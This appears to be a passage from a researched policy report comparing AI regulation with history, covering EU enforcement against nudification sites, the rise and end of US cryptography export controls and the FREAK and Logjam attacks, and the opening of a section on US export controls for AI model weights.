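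The researchers also tested whether ten sites had working safeguards. To avoid undressing a real person, they uploaded a photorealistic picture of someone who does not exist. No site rejected the picture for its content, eight started undressing the person in it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites seemed to rely mainly on checkboxes and pop-up warnings in which users confirm that they have consent.

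This test does not prove that any site broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the picture was invented. A site could have a safeguard that only a real person's photograph would trigger, though a checkbox is not that kind of safeguard. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process uploads or legal protection for tests with donated photographs of real people.

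A single day is also too short to judge enforcement. The count shows that the deadline achieved very little by itself, since only one site had gone offline. NewsIreland.EU reports that this site operated under Estonian law. Operators elsewhere may be harder to reach, which is one reason sites stay online.

National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, but some were readier than others. Germany gave the task to its Federal Network Agency, which received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, Koever reports. Austria had not yet named an authority, according to a press release from the Austrian Green party, Grüne (2026). Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier.

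The Commission itself first targeted the services through which people reach the sites. On 2 December it used its powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. These companies have addresses, lawyers and European revenue, so the Commission can enforce the law against them. The survey researchers had found that the sites still relied on mainstream firms such as Google and Cloudflare, and that Meta was running advertisements for the platform behind one of the sites.

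Earlier action in Australia shows that official pressure can work on the sites themselves. In November 2025, three nudify sites withdrew from the country after a formal warning from its internet regulator, according to Al Jazeera's *Australia clamps downs on ‘nudify’ sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (2025). The sites had been getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* adds that one UK-based company ran all three, so the regulator had an identifiable business to warn.

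Closing websites would not remove the models they use. At least two of the surveyed sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face prohibits non-consensual sexual images, but an AI Forensics audit of Spaces, small applications that people host on Hugging Face, found that only 3% of those audited moderated their own output, The Next Web reports. One Space could undress people although it had never been advertised for adult use. The EU's condition on foreseeable outcomes could cover a tool like this, but a regulator would first have to find it.

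Counting websites is at best an indirect measure of the harm. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the harm to politicians by searching for the names of all 720 MEPs on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures and similar material. They found 50 MEPs. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. In many cases, the name appeared only in a search result or a page title. Manipulated sexual images of eight MEPs, all women, were online at the time. Another 22 MEPs appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait or biography. Such a page need not host any forbidden image or AI system, so Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the ban to gateway sites.

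## What did governments restrict in cryptography, and how did the controls end?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, which is a secret number, can read it. Anyone who intercepts the message can try every possible key, but each extra bit of key length doubles the number of possibilities. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

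Cryptography can also show where a message came from without hiding it. The digital signatures in content credentials do this, as does a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver recalculates the tag, and if the tags don't match, somebody has changed the message or sent it without the key.

For decades the United States restricted exports of encryption but largely did not restrict authentication. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country. *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy*, a summary of the government's position in the mid-1990s, records that the administration did not want a law limiting domestic use.

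### Why the government treated encryption as a weapon

American intelligence agencies listen to foreign communications, and good encryption makes what they collect unreadable. A State Department official quoted in the Ninth Circuit appeals ruling *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) mentioned foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers among those who might use it. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by the Defense Department, reports that senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would spread in the long run and wanted export controls to slow it down. The government also learned through the controls what companies were making, because exporters had to explain a product to get a licence for it.

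The government kept two export lists. The State Department ran the Munitions List, for items "inherently military in character", and the Commerce Department ran a list of dual-use goods. Most encryption was on the Munitions List, where exporters had far fewer protections:

| | Munitions List | Commerce list |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a barred country |
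| Review by a judge | No | Yes |
| Similar products on sale abroad | Officials may consider them | Officials must consider them |

"Export" covered more than shipping a product. Giving technical data to a foreigner inside the United States also counted, as did a conversation. The order that restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 likewise covered foreign nationals living in the country, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*

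### From a government monopoly to a public science

These controls were easiest to run while the commercial market was small and the best techniques were secret. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had cryptography largely to itself. Until 1983 every export of a cryptographic product needed its own State Department licence.

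The government itself helped create a larger market for encryption. In 1975 its standards agency, now called NIST, proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher based on an IBM design, for federal use outside classified work. The standard shortened the key from 128 bits in IBM's original to 56. The NSA had recommended changes to the design, so critics suspected it of weakening the cipher. The shorter key did weaken it, but the National Research Council notes that some of the NSA's other changes seem to have strengthened it against an attack that few people then knew about. DES became a federal standard in 1977, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it.

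Meanwhile, university researchers were developing public-key cryptography. Each user has two keys and publishes one. Anyone can use the published key to encrypt a message, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it, so strangers can communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key. The same idea makes digital signatures possible.

In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, warning that a planned conference presentation would break the export rules. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, identifies the presentation as the original paper on RSA, a widely used public-key system, while the National Research Council, which does not name the employee, describes a talk by Stanford researchers including Martin Hellman. Officially, the employee acted without the agency's authority. The Stanford researchers consulted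 the university's lawyers and gave their talk.

The warning had some legal basis. The rules covered unclassified information that could be used to design or make anything on the Munitions List. According to a passage that Schneier quotes from *The Puzzle Palace*, James Bamford's book about the NSA, a literal reading of them seemed to require State Department approval before anyone spoke publicly on such a subject. The NSA also tried to control research in other ways. It had a secrecy order placed on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and later lifted it. In 1980 it offered to take over all funding of unclassified cryptographic research from the National Science Foundation, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy, but the White House decided that both agencies should continue to fund it. The same year, researchers began voluntarily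 sending papers to the NSA for review before publication. The agency asked for few changes, and the National Research Council found no lasting chilling effect on academic work. Research therefore stayed mostly public, but the products built on it still needed licences.

### The 40-bit limit

Encryption was also moving from special equipment into ordinary software. A word processor or web browser might include it as one feature among hundreds, and software companies did not want to apply for an arms licence for every foreign sale. The State Department gradually relaxed the rules. From 1983 it allowed one licence to cover many customers. In 1992 it agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market software could move to the Commerce Department's list if it used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key.

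The conditions required that users be unable to alter the encryption. The State Department would also send the company a key and some test data, and the company had to return the data correctly encrypted. Officials controlled some programs that contained no cryptography, because they had a "socket" into which a user could plug a cipher. Products intended only for banking or money transactions, however, could use encryption of any strength, because national security officials thought the financial system was worth protecting.

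The National Research Council found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was most likely a political compromise. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, recovered a message that Netscape's browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers for eight days. In January 1996 a student at MIT did the same in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer. It tested more than 830,000 keys a second, a speed at which trying every 40-bit key would have taken 15 days and trying every 56-bit key about 2,700 years. These demonstrations persuaded many people that the encryption American companies could freely export was too weak to protect businesses.

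### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong public-key encryption for their e-mail. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, although nobody had a licence to export it. Zimmermann was placed under criminal investigation, which ended in early 1996 without charges. Decius (1996) reports in a mailing-list post, *NRC crypto breifing*, that an audience member at a public briefing that November asked about the State Department's "GROSS FAILURE" to prosecute, since the program was "military strength" and already "out there". The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether putting a free program on the internet was an illegal export. PGP remained available, and the case left the export rules unchanged.

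The administration also worried about encryption within the country. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES, and officials feared a mass market for telephones that the police could not tap. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip as an alternative. It would encrypt calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher supplied by the NSA, but a copy of the key would be held "in escrow" so that authorised law enforcement officers could decrypt the calls.

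Almost all the written comments NIST received opposed the plan, but NIST adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. AT&T put Clipper in its telephone device, and in 1995 the Defense Department specified a related card in an order for 750,000 encryption products. Nobody outside the government had to buy Clipper, though, and people could still buy DES products in the United States.

The administration then used export licences to promote key escrow. In 1995 it proposed easing exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits, provided the keys were properly escrowed. The rules of late 1996 offered to let companies export 56-bit DES in a bargain tied to key escrow. *New crypto regs outlaw financing non-US development* (1996), another mailing-list post, calls this the "carrot and stick" provision. A rule in the Federal Register (1996) kept escrow software under export controls even when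 it was publicly available, although public availability freed most other software from them.

### Snuffle, and the move to the Commerce Department

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program less than four printed pages long. In June 1992 he asked the State Department whether this required a licence. According to *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), a ruling by a federal district court in California, the department replied in August that Snuffle was a defence article. The department added that a commercial product containing Snuffle might not need its approval, so the published idea could face stricter control than a finished product.

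Bernstein asked again in 1993, listing the academic paper, the two program files and two sets of instructions in English as separate items. The department classified all five as defence articles. In June 1995, after Bernstein had sued, it said the rules covered the programs and the instructions but not the paper. In 1996 it added that people could publish or teach the instructions, but needed a licence if they meant to help a foreigner operate encryption software.

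Snuffle was partly a protest against the rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, such as those that content credentials use to detect changes. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd because many public hash functions could easily be turned into ciphers, and he built Snuffle to show this. The published code did not include a hash function, so users had to add one before the program could encrypt anything.

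On 9 December 1996 the district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that the State Department's licensing of encryption software violated the First Amendment because it was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. But President Clinton had already decided to move control of most encryption to the Commerce Department. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), a memorandum of 15 November, cited the growing civilian use of encryption to protect privacy and the economic importance of the market. It kept products designed for military use on the Munitions List. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) made the change on 30 December.

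Exporters gained less from the move to the Commerce list than a comparison of the two lists would imply, because Clinton withheld some of the Commerce list's main advantages. In the executive order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), he declared that exports could do harm even where foreign companies sold comparable products. Officials could take those products into account but did not have to. The Justice Department gained a vote on the boards that reviewed licences, and the new rules allowed no appeal to a judge. The rules treated source code, the version of a program that people write and read, as a product rather than information, on the ground that a computer can easily convert it into a working program. Putting it online counted as exporting it, unless the person responsible took adequate precautions against transfers abroad. Printed source code needed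 no licence, but the same code on a floppy disk did, and the government reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan.

### The court ruling and the rule of January 2000

Bernstein added the Commerce Department to the lawsuit. Judge Patel ruled against the new regulations in August 1997 and barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein or others who wanted to use, discuss or publish the program. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the judge suspended this order two weeks later, pending appeal.

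On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld Judge Patel's decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs, so code does not lose constitutional protection just because a computer can also run it. The licensing system failed partly because officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which hardly limited them. They also had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow, did not cover all software, and took no position on object code, the form that a computer runs.

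Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that source code is mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. He thought most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret, and only a few want to discuss it. Academics such as Bernstein might still win protection for their own publications, he argued, but that did not justify striking down the whole licensing system. An Ohio court had reached a similar conclusion in 1998 in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor. The government let him export a textbook about computers and the law without a licence but required licences for the accompanying programs. The dissent seems right about most users and the majority about cryptographers. They disagreed mainly about which group's use of source code should determine the outcome.

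According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before that panel could do so.

The government had been loosening the controls for some time. In December 1998 it made exports easier for the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, insurers, health organisations and online shops, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (1999). That month the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement under which countries coordinate export controls, also agreed to free some products with shorter keys. On 16 September 1999 the White House announced a much larger change, which took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) made three main changes:

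- Companies could export encryption with keys of any length to individuals, businesses and other customers outside government, usually after a one-time technical review. If the bureau raised no objection, they could begin 30 days after submitting a complete request.
- Retail products, such as widely sold software, could also go to foreign governments.
- Anyone could post free, public source code online without a review, as long as they had sent the bureau the internet address or a copy by then.

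Foreign employees of American companies also no longer needed an export licence to work on encryption in the United States, according to USIA (2000), a government information service. Sales of other encryption products to foreign governments still needed licences, and the rule kept the restrictions on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Companies could still use escrow, but no longer needed it to sell strong encryption to private customers.

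It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed. The source-code exemption gave programmers such as Bernstein much of what they wanted just as the government faced a rehearing. But in the rule, the bureau explained the exemption as a response to open-source software, and the wider change as a way to balance security with privacy and commerce. Competition with Europe also mattered. American companies feared that the European Union (EU) would let encryption move freely among its members, and the bureau promised in the January rule that American companies would not be at a disadvantage. In October 2000 it issued another rule, also called *Revisions to Encryption Items*, which removed the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private buyers for the EU and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia.

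Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, describe the EU's decision to abolish controls within the union as the practical end of the old system. They also cite the historians Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, who attribute the American change to larger developments such as the end of the Cold War, globalisation and the growth of the computer industry. These explanations are compatible, because long-term changes made the controls harder to maintain, while the lawsuit and European competition help explain why they ended when they did.

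### Hiding a message and proving its origin

Throughout these changes, the government treated secrecy and authentication differently. The Munitions List, which Schneier reprints, covered cryptography "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality". It exempted products that only calculated a message authentication code (MAC) or something similar, to check that nobody had altered a text or to confirm a user's identity. Control of products that did not provide secrecy began moving to the Commerce Department case by case in 1987, and all of them had moved by 1990. The National Research Council explains that officials thought the benefits of making these tools widely available outweighed the drawbacks. A MAC leaves the message readable, so an intelligence agency that intercepts the message can still read it.

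The controls on secrecy also affected authentication. Kerberos, a system that checks the identity of people using a computer network, could also encrypt their connections. Encryption took up only a small part of the code, but most sites distributing Kerberos removed all the cryptographic code to avoid breaking the rules, including the code that checked identities. One company removed every cryptographic feature from a product because it expected trouble with export licences. The sites and the company might have qualified for the exemption with versions that only authenticated users, but they did not know or did not want to risk finding out.

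In March 1998 Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, challenged the distinction between authentication and encryption. *Chaffing and Winnowing* (Rivest, 1998) showed that authentication tags could keep a message secret without encryption.

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the two-bit message 10, and they share a secret authentication key. Alice sends each bit in its own packet, with a number giving its place in the message and a tag calculated from the number, the bit and the key. Both packets are perfectly readable. Then someone adds a dummy packet for each place, containing the opposite bit and a random tag. The eavesdropper sees four packets:

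| Place | Bit | Tag | What Bob finds with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 735208 | Wrong tag, so he discards it |
| 1 | 1 | 482913 | Correct tag, so he keeps it |
| 2 | 0 | 170556 | Correct tag, so he keeps it |
| 2 | 1 | 926341 | Wrong tag, so he discards it |

Bob recovers 10. The eavesdropper sees both a 0 and a 1 for each place, so the message could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. Sorting the packets by place and bit, as in the table, keeps their order from revealing which are genuine. To identify the genuine packets, the eavesdropper would need the key or a way to break the tags. In practice, tags would be much longer. A dummy's random 64-bit tag would be correct by chance only about once in 10¹⁹ times.

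This version is inefficient. Rivest estimated that each one-bit packet might take about 100 bits, so the two-bit message and its dummies would take about 400. For longer messages, Alice could first scramble the whole text with a method that needs no key. Anyone could unscramble it, but only with every block present and correct. If 100 of the blocks each had one dummy alternative, an eavesdropper would face 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and the other blocks would need no dummies.

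Whoever adds the dummies doesn't need the authentication key. In Rivest's example, Charles, who runs Alice's internet service, adds them without being asked. Alice and Bob have only used authentication, which they could freely export, and Charles has only added random data. None of them has encrypted anything or holds a decryption key that could be put in escrow, yet nobody without the authentication key can read the message.

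Markoff's New York Times article *New Method To Veil Data Could Upstage Export Policy* (1998) reported that the technique could get round the export rules, but it was less certain that every use of it would have been legal. Rivest conceded that it counts as encryption if the word covers every method of keeping a message confidential, and the Munitions List had defined the systems it covered by their capability for secrecy. A company that sold a single program for both authenticating messages and adding the dummies might well have needed a licence. Controlling the two steps separately would have been much harder, because authentication software was exempt and almost any programmer could write the software that adds the dummies.

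A legal line between secrecy and authentication therefore works only if people don't combine permitted tools to get the forbidden result. A government could try to close this gap by demanding access to authentication keys, but anyone who holds such a key can forge messages as well as read them. Rivest warned that a thief might use stolen keys to take control of power systems or air traffic control. A dishonest police officer could also add dummies to two people's ordinary messages and then accuse them of hiding something. A government could instead ban any activity that produces secrecy, but this might catch people like Charles, or a satellite operator whose link happens to mix several customers' packets. Rivest concluded that regulating confidentiality by regulating encryption must fail. His conclusion holds for anyone determined enough to assemble the parts, but it is too strong if the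 aim is only to delay the spread of convenient products, as intelligence officials described it.

The government kept the distinction anyway. The January 2000 rule confirmed that tools that only calculate MACs remained outside the main encryption controls. *Authentication and other uses of encryption that are not controlled* (2024), guidance from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that now runs the controls, also excludes these tools. It likewise excludes digital signatures and other ways of proving the origin and integrity of data, which is what a content credential does.

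## What did the cryptography controls achieve, and who paid for them?

Opponents of AI export controls often cite the encryption rules as a failed policy. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes one verdict that there was "little evidence that they were actually achieving their stated goals". Whether that is fair depends on the goal. There is fairly good evidence that the controls delayed the general spread of strong encryption, but little that they denied it to serious adversaries. They also left ordinary people with weaker protection, and some of that damage surfaced only in 2015.

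### The case that the controls bought time

The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide to a "nontrivial" degree, which was the delay senior intelligence officials had wanted. Most people get encryption inside software they bought for some other reason. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and the controls clearly limited what they could sell abroad. Few foreign companies filled the gap with word processors or browsers that had encryption built in. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from foreign manufacturers.

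The export controls also weakened the encryption many Americans used, even though US law allowed any encryption, because the weaker version was often the default. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser that could use 128-bit keys, but it weakened the version on its website because foreigners could download it too. Downloading was easier, so far more Americans had the weak version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Americans could replace it with a stronger one, but the Council expected that many would not bother. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, so the administration could use export rules to influence what Americans bought. The FBI told the Council that the controls "may well have slowed" sales of encryption products in the United States.

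An agency that intercepts huge amounts of traffic cares more about what most people use than about what a determined person can find. The Council used this reasoning to explain the government's interest in Zimmermann's PGP program, saying that two copies abroad would not threaten national security but 20 million might. The same reasoning partly explains the distinction between printed source code and the same code on a disk. Cryptographers mocked that distinction by asking whether officials thought terrorists couldn't type. The Council replied that typing gave an adversary another chance to make mistakes, and that controls of this sort depend on many small obstacles.

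The main objection is that few Americans used encryption either, so low use abroad might reflect indifference to security. The Council thought indifference and the controls had probably both contributed. But the United States is a poor comparison, because the export rules had also weakened the products Americans used.

Diffie and Landau attribute the end of the controls to long-term changes. In Ruohonen and Kimppa's summary of the history, these changes made the controls increasingly hard to maintain, but the controls could still have caused a delay. The National Research Council likewise thought that export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge.

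### How much leaked abroad

Critics of the controls counted encryption products made outside the United States. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began a survey in 1993 and by December 1997 had found 656 from 29 countries. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) raised the count to 805 products from 35 countries. Of these, 139 came from Britain and 104 from Germany. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers with longer keys than DES.

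*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) reports that the fight over the export rules prompted the 1999 survey. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey. The 1999 report lists the products, however, so anyone could check the count. The larger problem is that the survey counts a program used by one bank the same as a browser with millions of users. It shows that a foreign buyer who wanted strong encryption could get it, but not how many did.

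It also does not show how well the products worked. The Council read the manuals and brochures of several foreign products and found serious flaws. One British program accepted a single-character key, which an attacker could guess almost at once. Hoffman and colleagues, who had bought or downloaded a larger collection of products, judged foreign and American quality to be about equal on average. The Council did not think American products were safer either, and cited a reviewer with no training in cryptography who opened the protected files of four out of eight popular American programs in less than two hours.

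PGP spread abroad without any foreign company's help. Zimmermann wanted people to share it on disks and warned them not to use it outside the United States, but someone else posted it to an internet discussion group. By 1996 it was one of the internet's most widely used systems for secure e-mail. Users had to find a separate program and learn to manage keys, so PGP mainly reached people who already cared about privacy.

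Companies also had legal ways around the rules. An American firm could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add the encryption and sell the result from its own country. RSA Data Security, which owned the RC2 and RC4 ciphers, announced a partnership with the Chinese government, whose scientists would develop new encryption software.

### Serious adversaries

The controls did much less to keep encryption from the governments that American intelligence most wanted to monitor. Major powers design their own ciphers, as the United States does, and the Council reported that some foreign targets already used encryption that was unbreakable in practice. Hostile states without the expertise to design ciphers were the least likely to worry about pirating American software, and one smuggled copy could supply any number of users.

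That leaves smaller governments, companies and groups that had no cryptographers and would not go to much trouble to find a good product. Even a well-protected government may deal with suppliers, banks and junior officials who use ordinary software, so an intelligence agency could learn something about a serious adversary without breaking its ciphers. This is a plausible benefit of delay, but the evidence for it would be classified.

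### Breaking the permitted keys

A key short enough for the NSA to break is also short enough for anyone else with sufficient computing power. In 1995 and early 1996, researchers and students needed about eight days to find a 40-bit key. In January 1997 RSA Data Security began offering cash prizes to anyone who could break keys of various lengths, and the times fell quickly:

| Date | Key | Who found it | Time | Equipment |
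|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 40-bit | Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley | 3.5 hours | About 250 workstations |
| June 1997 | 56-bit DES | DESCHALL, a volunteer project | Under five months from the start of the contest | Thousands of computers linked over the internet |
| February 1998 | 56-bit DES | distributed.net, a volunteer network | About 40 days | Thousands of computers linked over the internet |
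| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group | 56 hours | One purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 |

The volunteers' attacks cost very little extra because they used spare time on computers that people already owned. The Foundation's machine tested about 90 billion keys a second. It could try every 56-bit key in about nine days, whereas the MIT student's computer would have taken about 2,700 years. It could try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. Trying every 128-bit key would have taken it about 10²⁰ years, so the demonstrations showed that the permitted key lengths were weak but did not threaten strong encryption.

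They also weakened the argument for delay. In 1992, when the government agreed to the 40-bit limit, officials could hope that few others would be able to read what the NSA could. By 1998 a company spying on a rival, or a well-funded criminal group, could have afforded a machine like the Foundation's. Ruohonen and Kimppa list the evidence against weak ciphers among the reasons the Clinton administration's policy failed at home and abroad.

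### Who paid at the time

American software companies complained most, but nobody could measure their losses, because a customer who chose a foreign supplier might not explain why, and one who expected trouble over a licence might never approach an American company. The Council estimated the affected market at anywhere from a few hundred million dollars a year, counting only security products, to tens of billions, counting everything that might include encryption. National security officials thought the industry's own figures were considerably too high.

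An American bank wanted to use encryption at its branch in China, but the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. In Germany, a new company, Brokat, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. According to a 1998 report by government advisers that Hoffman and colleagues quote, Brokat won half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue. If the advisers were right, the controls cost American companies sales of banking software as well as encryption. Small American firms seldom had lawyers who understood the licensing rules, and the Council thought these firms were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

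The controls left foreign customers with weak keys. The Commerce Department and the NSA acknowledged in their study that few of these customers could judge a product's real strength. The controls also harmed businesses with foreign offices. Intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files at a multinational's customer support office in China. Encrypting the files would have reduced the damage, but the export rules had made that difficult because a Chinese company owned the site.

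The criminal investigation of Zimmermann lasted about three years. The rules were so vague that other researchers could not tell whether they were allowed to teach cryptography to a class with foreign students. The government rarely enforced these rules, but the Council warned that people could break them without knowing it. Until 1996, an American who took a laptop with encryption software on a business trip needed a temporary export licence. Some companies criticised the system to the Council only in confidence, because they feared that public criticism would harm their next licence application.

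### The weak modes left in web software

When a browser opens a secure website, the browser and the site first agree on an encryption method. Early versions of the web's security protocol included deliberately weak methods, known as export-grade, to comply with the American rules. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) notes that developers were supposed to stop using these methods under a later version of the protocol, but mainstream software still supported them. This seemed safe because modern browsers no longer requested them.

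On 3 March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which made browsers use these methods anyway. It had four steps:

1. The browser asks the website for a strong connection. An attacker between them, such as someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi, changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
2. The website replies with a 512-bit RSA key, the longest that the old rules allowed for this purpose in mass-market software.
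3. The browser has a bug that makes it accept the short key, although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker finds the two prime numbers that multiply to give the key, and can then read and change everything the two sides send.

A 512-bit RSA key is much weaker than its length suggests, because an attacker can factor it instead of trying every possibility. In 2015 this took several hours on ordinary hardware. A website often kept the same key until its server restarted, so an attacker could use one factored key against many visitors. The bug affected Internet Explorer, Apple's Safari and several Android browsers. *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) points out that programmers had implemented each encryption method correctly, and that the weakness came from how the export and ordinary methods interacted.

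Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that accepted export-grade RSA keys, and kept scanning as operators repaired them:

| Servers tested | Vulnerable on 3 March 2015 | Vulnerable after early repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Secure servers at the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

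The first figure overstates how many separate organisations had kept the weak methods. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability*, thought that most of the affected sites belonged to content delivery networks such as Akamai, which run huge numbers of servers for other companies. This also helps to explain the rapid fall, since one network could repair many servers at once. The affected sites included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and, according to slides published by the French security association OSSIR (2015), the NSA.

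A second attack, Logjam, followed in May 2015. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 4, divides 5⁴ = 625 by 23, and sends Bob the remainder, 4. Bob secretly picks 3 and sends Alice the remainder of 5³ = 125, which is 10. Alice raises Bob's 10 to her secret power 4, and Bob raises Alice's 4 to his secret power 3. Both results leave a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, and this becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 4 and 10, but has to work out one of the secret powers to get the key. This is easy with 23 but extremely hard with a long enough prime number.

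Export-grade Diffie-Hellman used primes of at most 512 bits. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that most of the work of breaking it depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that work once and reuse the result. After a week of preparation for one 512-bit prime, they could break each connection that used it in about a minute. They found that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular domains accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman, and 82% of those used the same prime. This time the flaw was in the protocol rather than the browsers. Browsers could not distinguish an export-grade reply from an ordinary one, so their makers had to program them to reject short primes altogether.

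Nadia Heninger, who worked on Logjam, lists a third attack, DROWN, in the slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. DROWN affected 25% of popular sites in March 2016. All these percentages are for sites that an attacker could have targeted, not for detected thefts.

Programmers shared the blame with the government, because they kept adding and supporting weak methods that no law required. The most common of the 512-bit primes entered Apache, a widely used web server program, in 2005, five years after the United States had dropped most of its controls. But without the export rules, programmers would have had little reason to build deliberately weak versions into the protocol.

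### The missing comparison

The length of the delay remains a guess, because nobody could observe the 1990s without controls. Strong encryption might have become standard in browsers and office software several years earlier, or it might have spread almost as slowly because customers showed little interest and companies had other features to sell.

In the Logjam scans of March 2015, fifteen years after the main controls ended, only 539,000 of the million most popular domains offered an encrypted connection of any strength. Habit and cost can evidently hold back encryption even without export rules. But the controls may have shaped those habits, and the people who most needed encryption in the 1990s may have been readier to adopt it than the average website owner.

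The benefit to intelligence is even harder to judge from outside. Thirteen of the Council's 16 committee members had security clearances and could see classified material. The committee recommended relaxing the controls step by step without abolishing them, so people who knew more than the public did not regard them as worthless in 1996. That was before anyone had publicly broken a DES key, and nearly two decades before FREAK and Logjam showed how the weak methods would harm later users.

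## What happened when the United States put export controls on two AI models?

The US government has twice tried to control AI models through export law. In January 2025 it issued a detailed rule, which it never enforced. In June 2026 it sent a private letter to Anthropic, which withdrew two models from every customer that evening.

### The rule of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold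 New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the largest models of the time had been trained with about half the US threshold, so the rule covered no existing model.

Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could move these weights to most of the world without a licence if they stored them securely. Officials would normally refuse applications to send the weights to companies based anywhere else.

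The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Restricting a closed model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one for free. Under this exemption, the rule would loosen automatically whenever anyone, even a Chinese company, published a stronger open model, because American firms could then export closed models up to that level.

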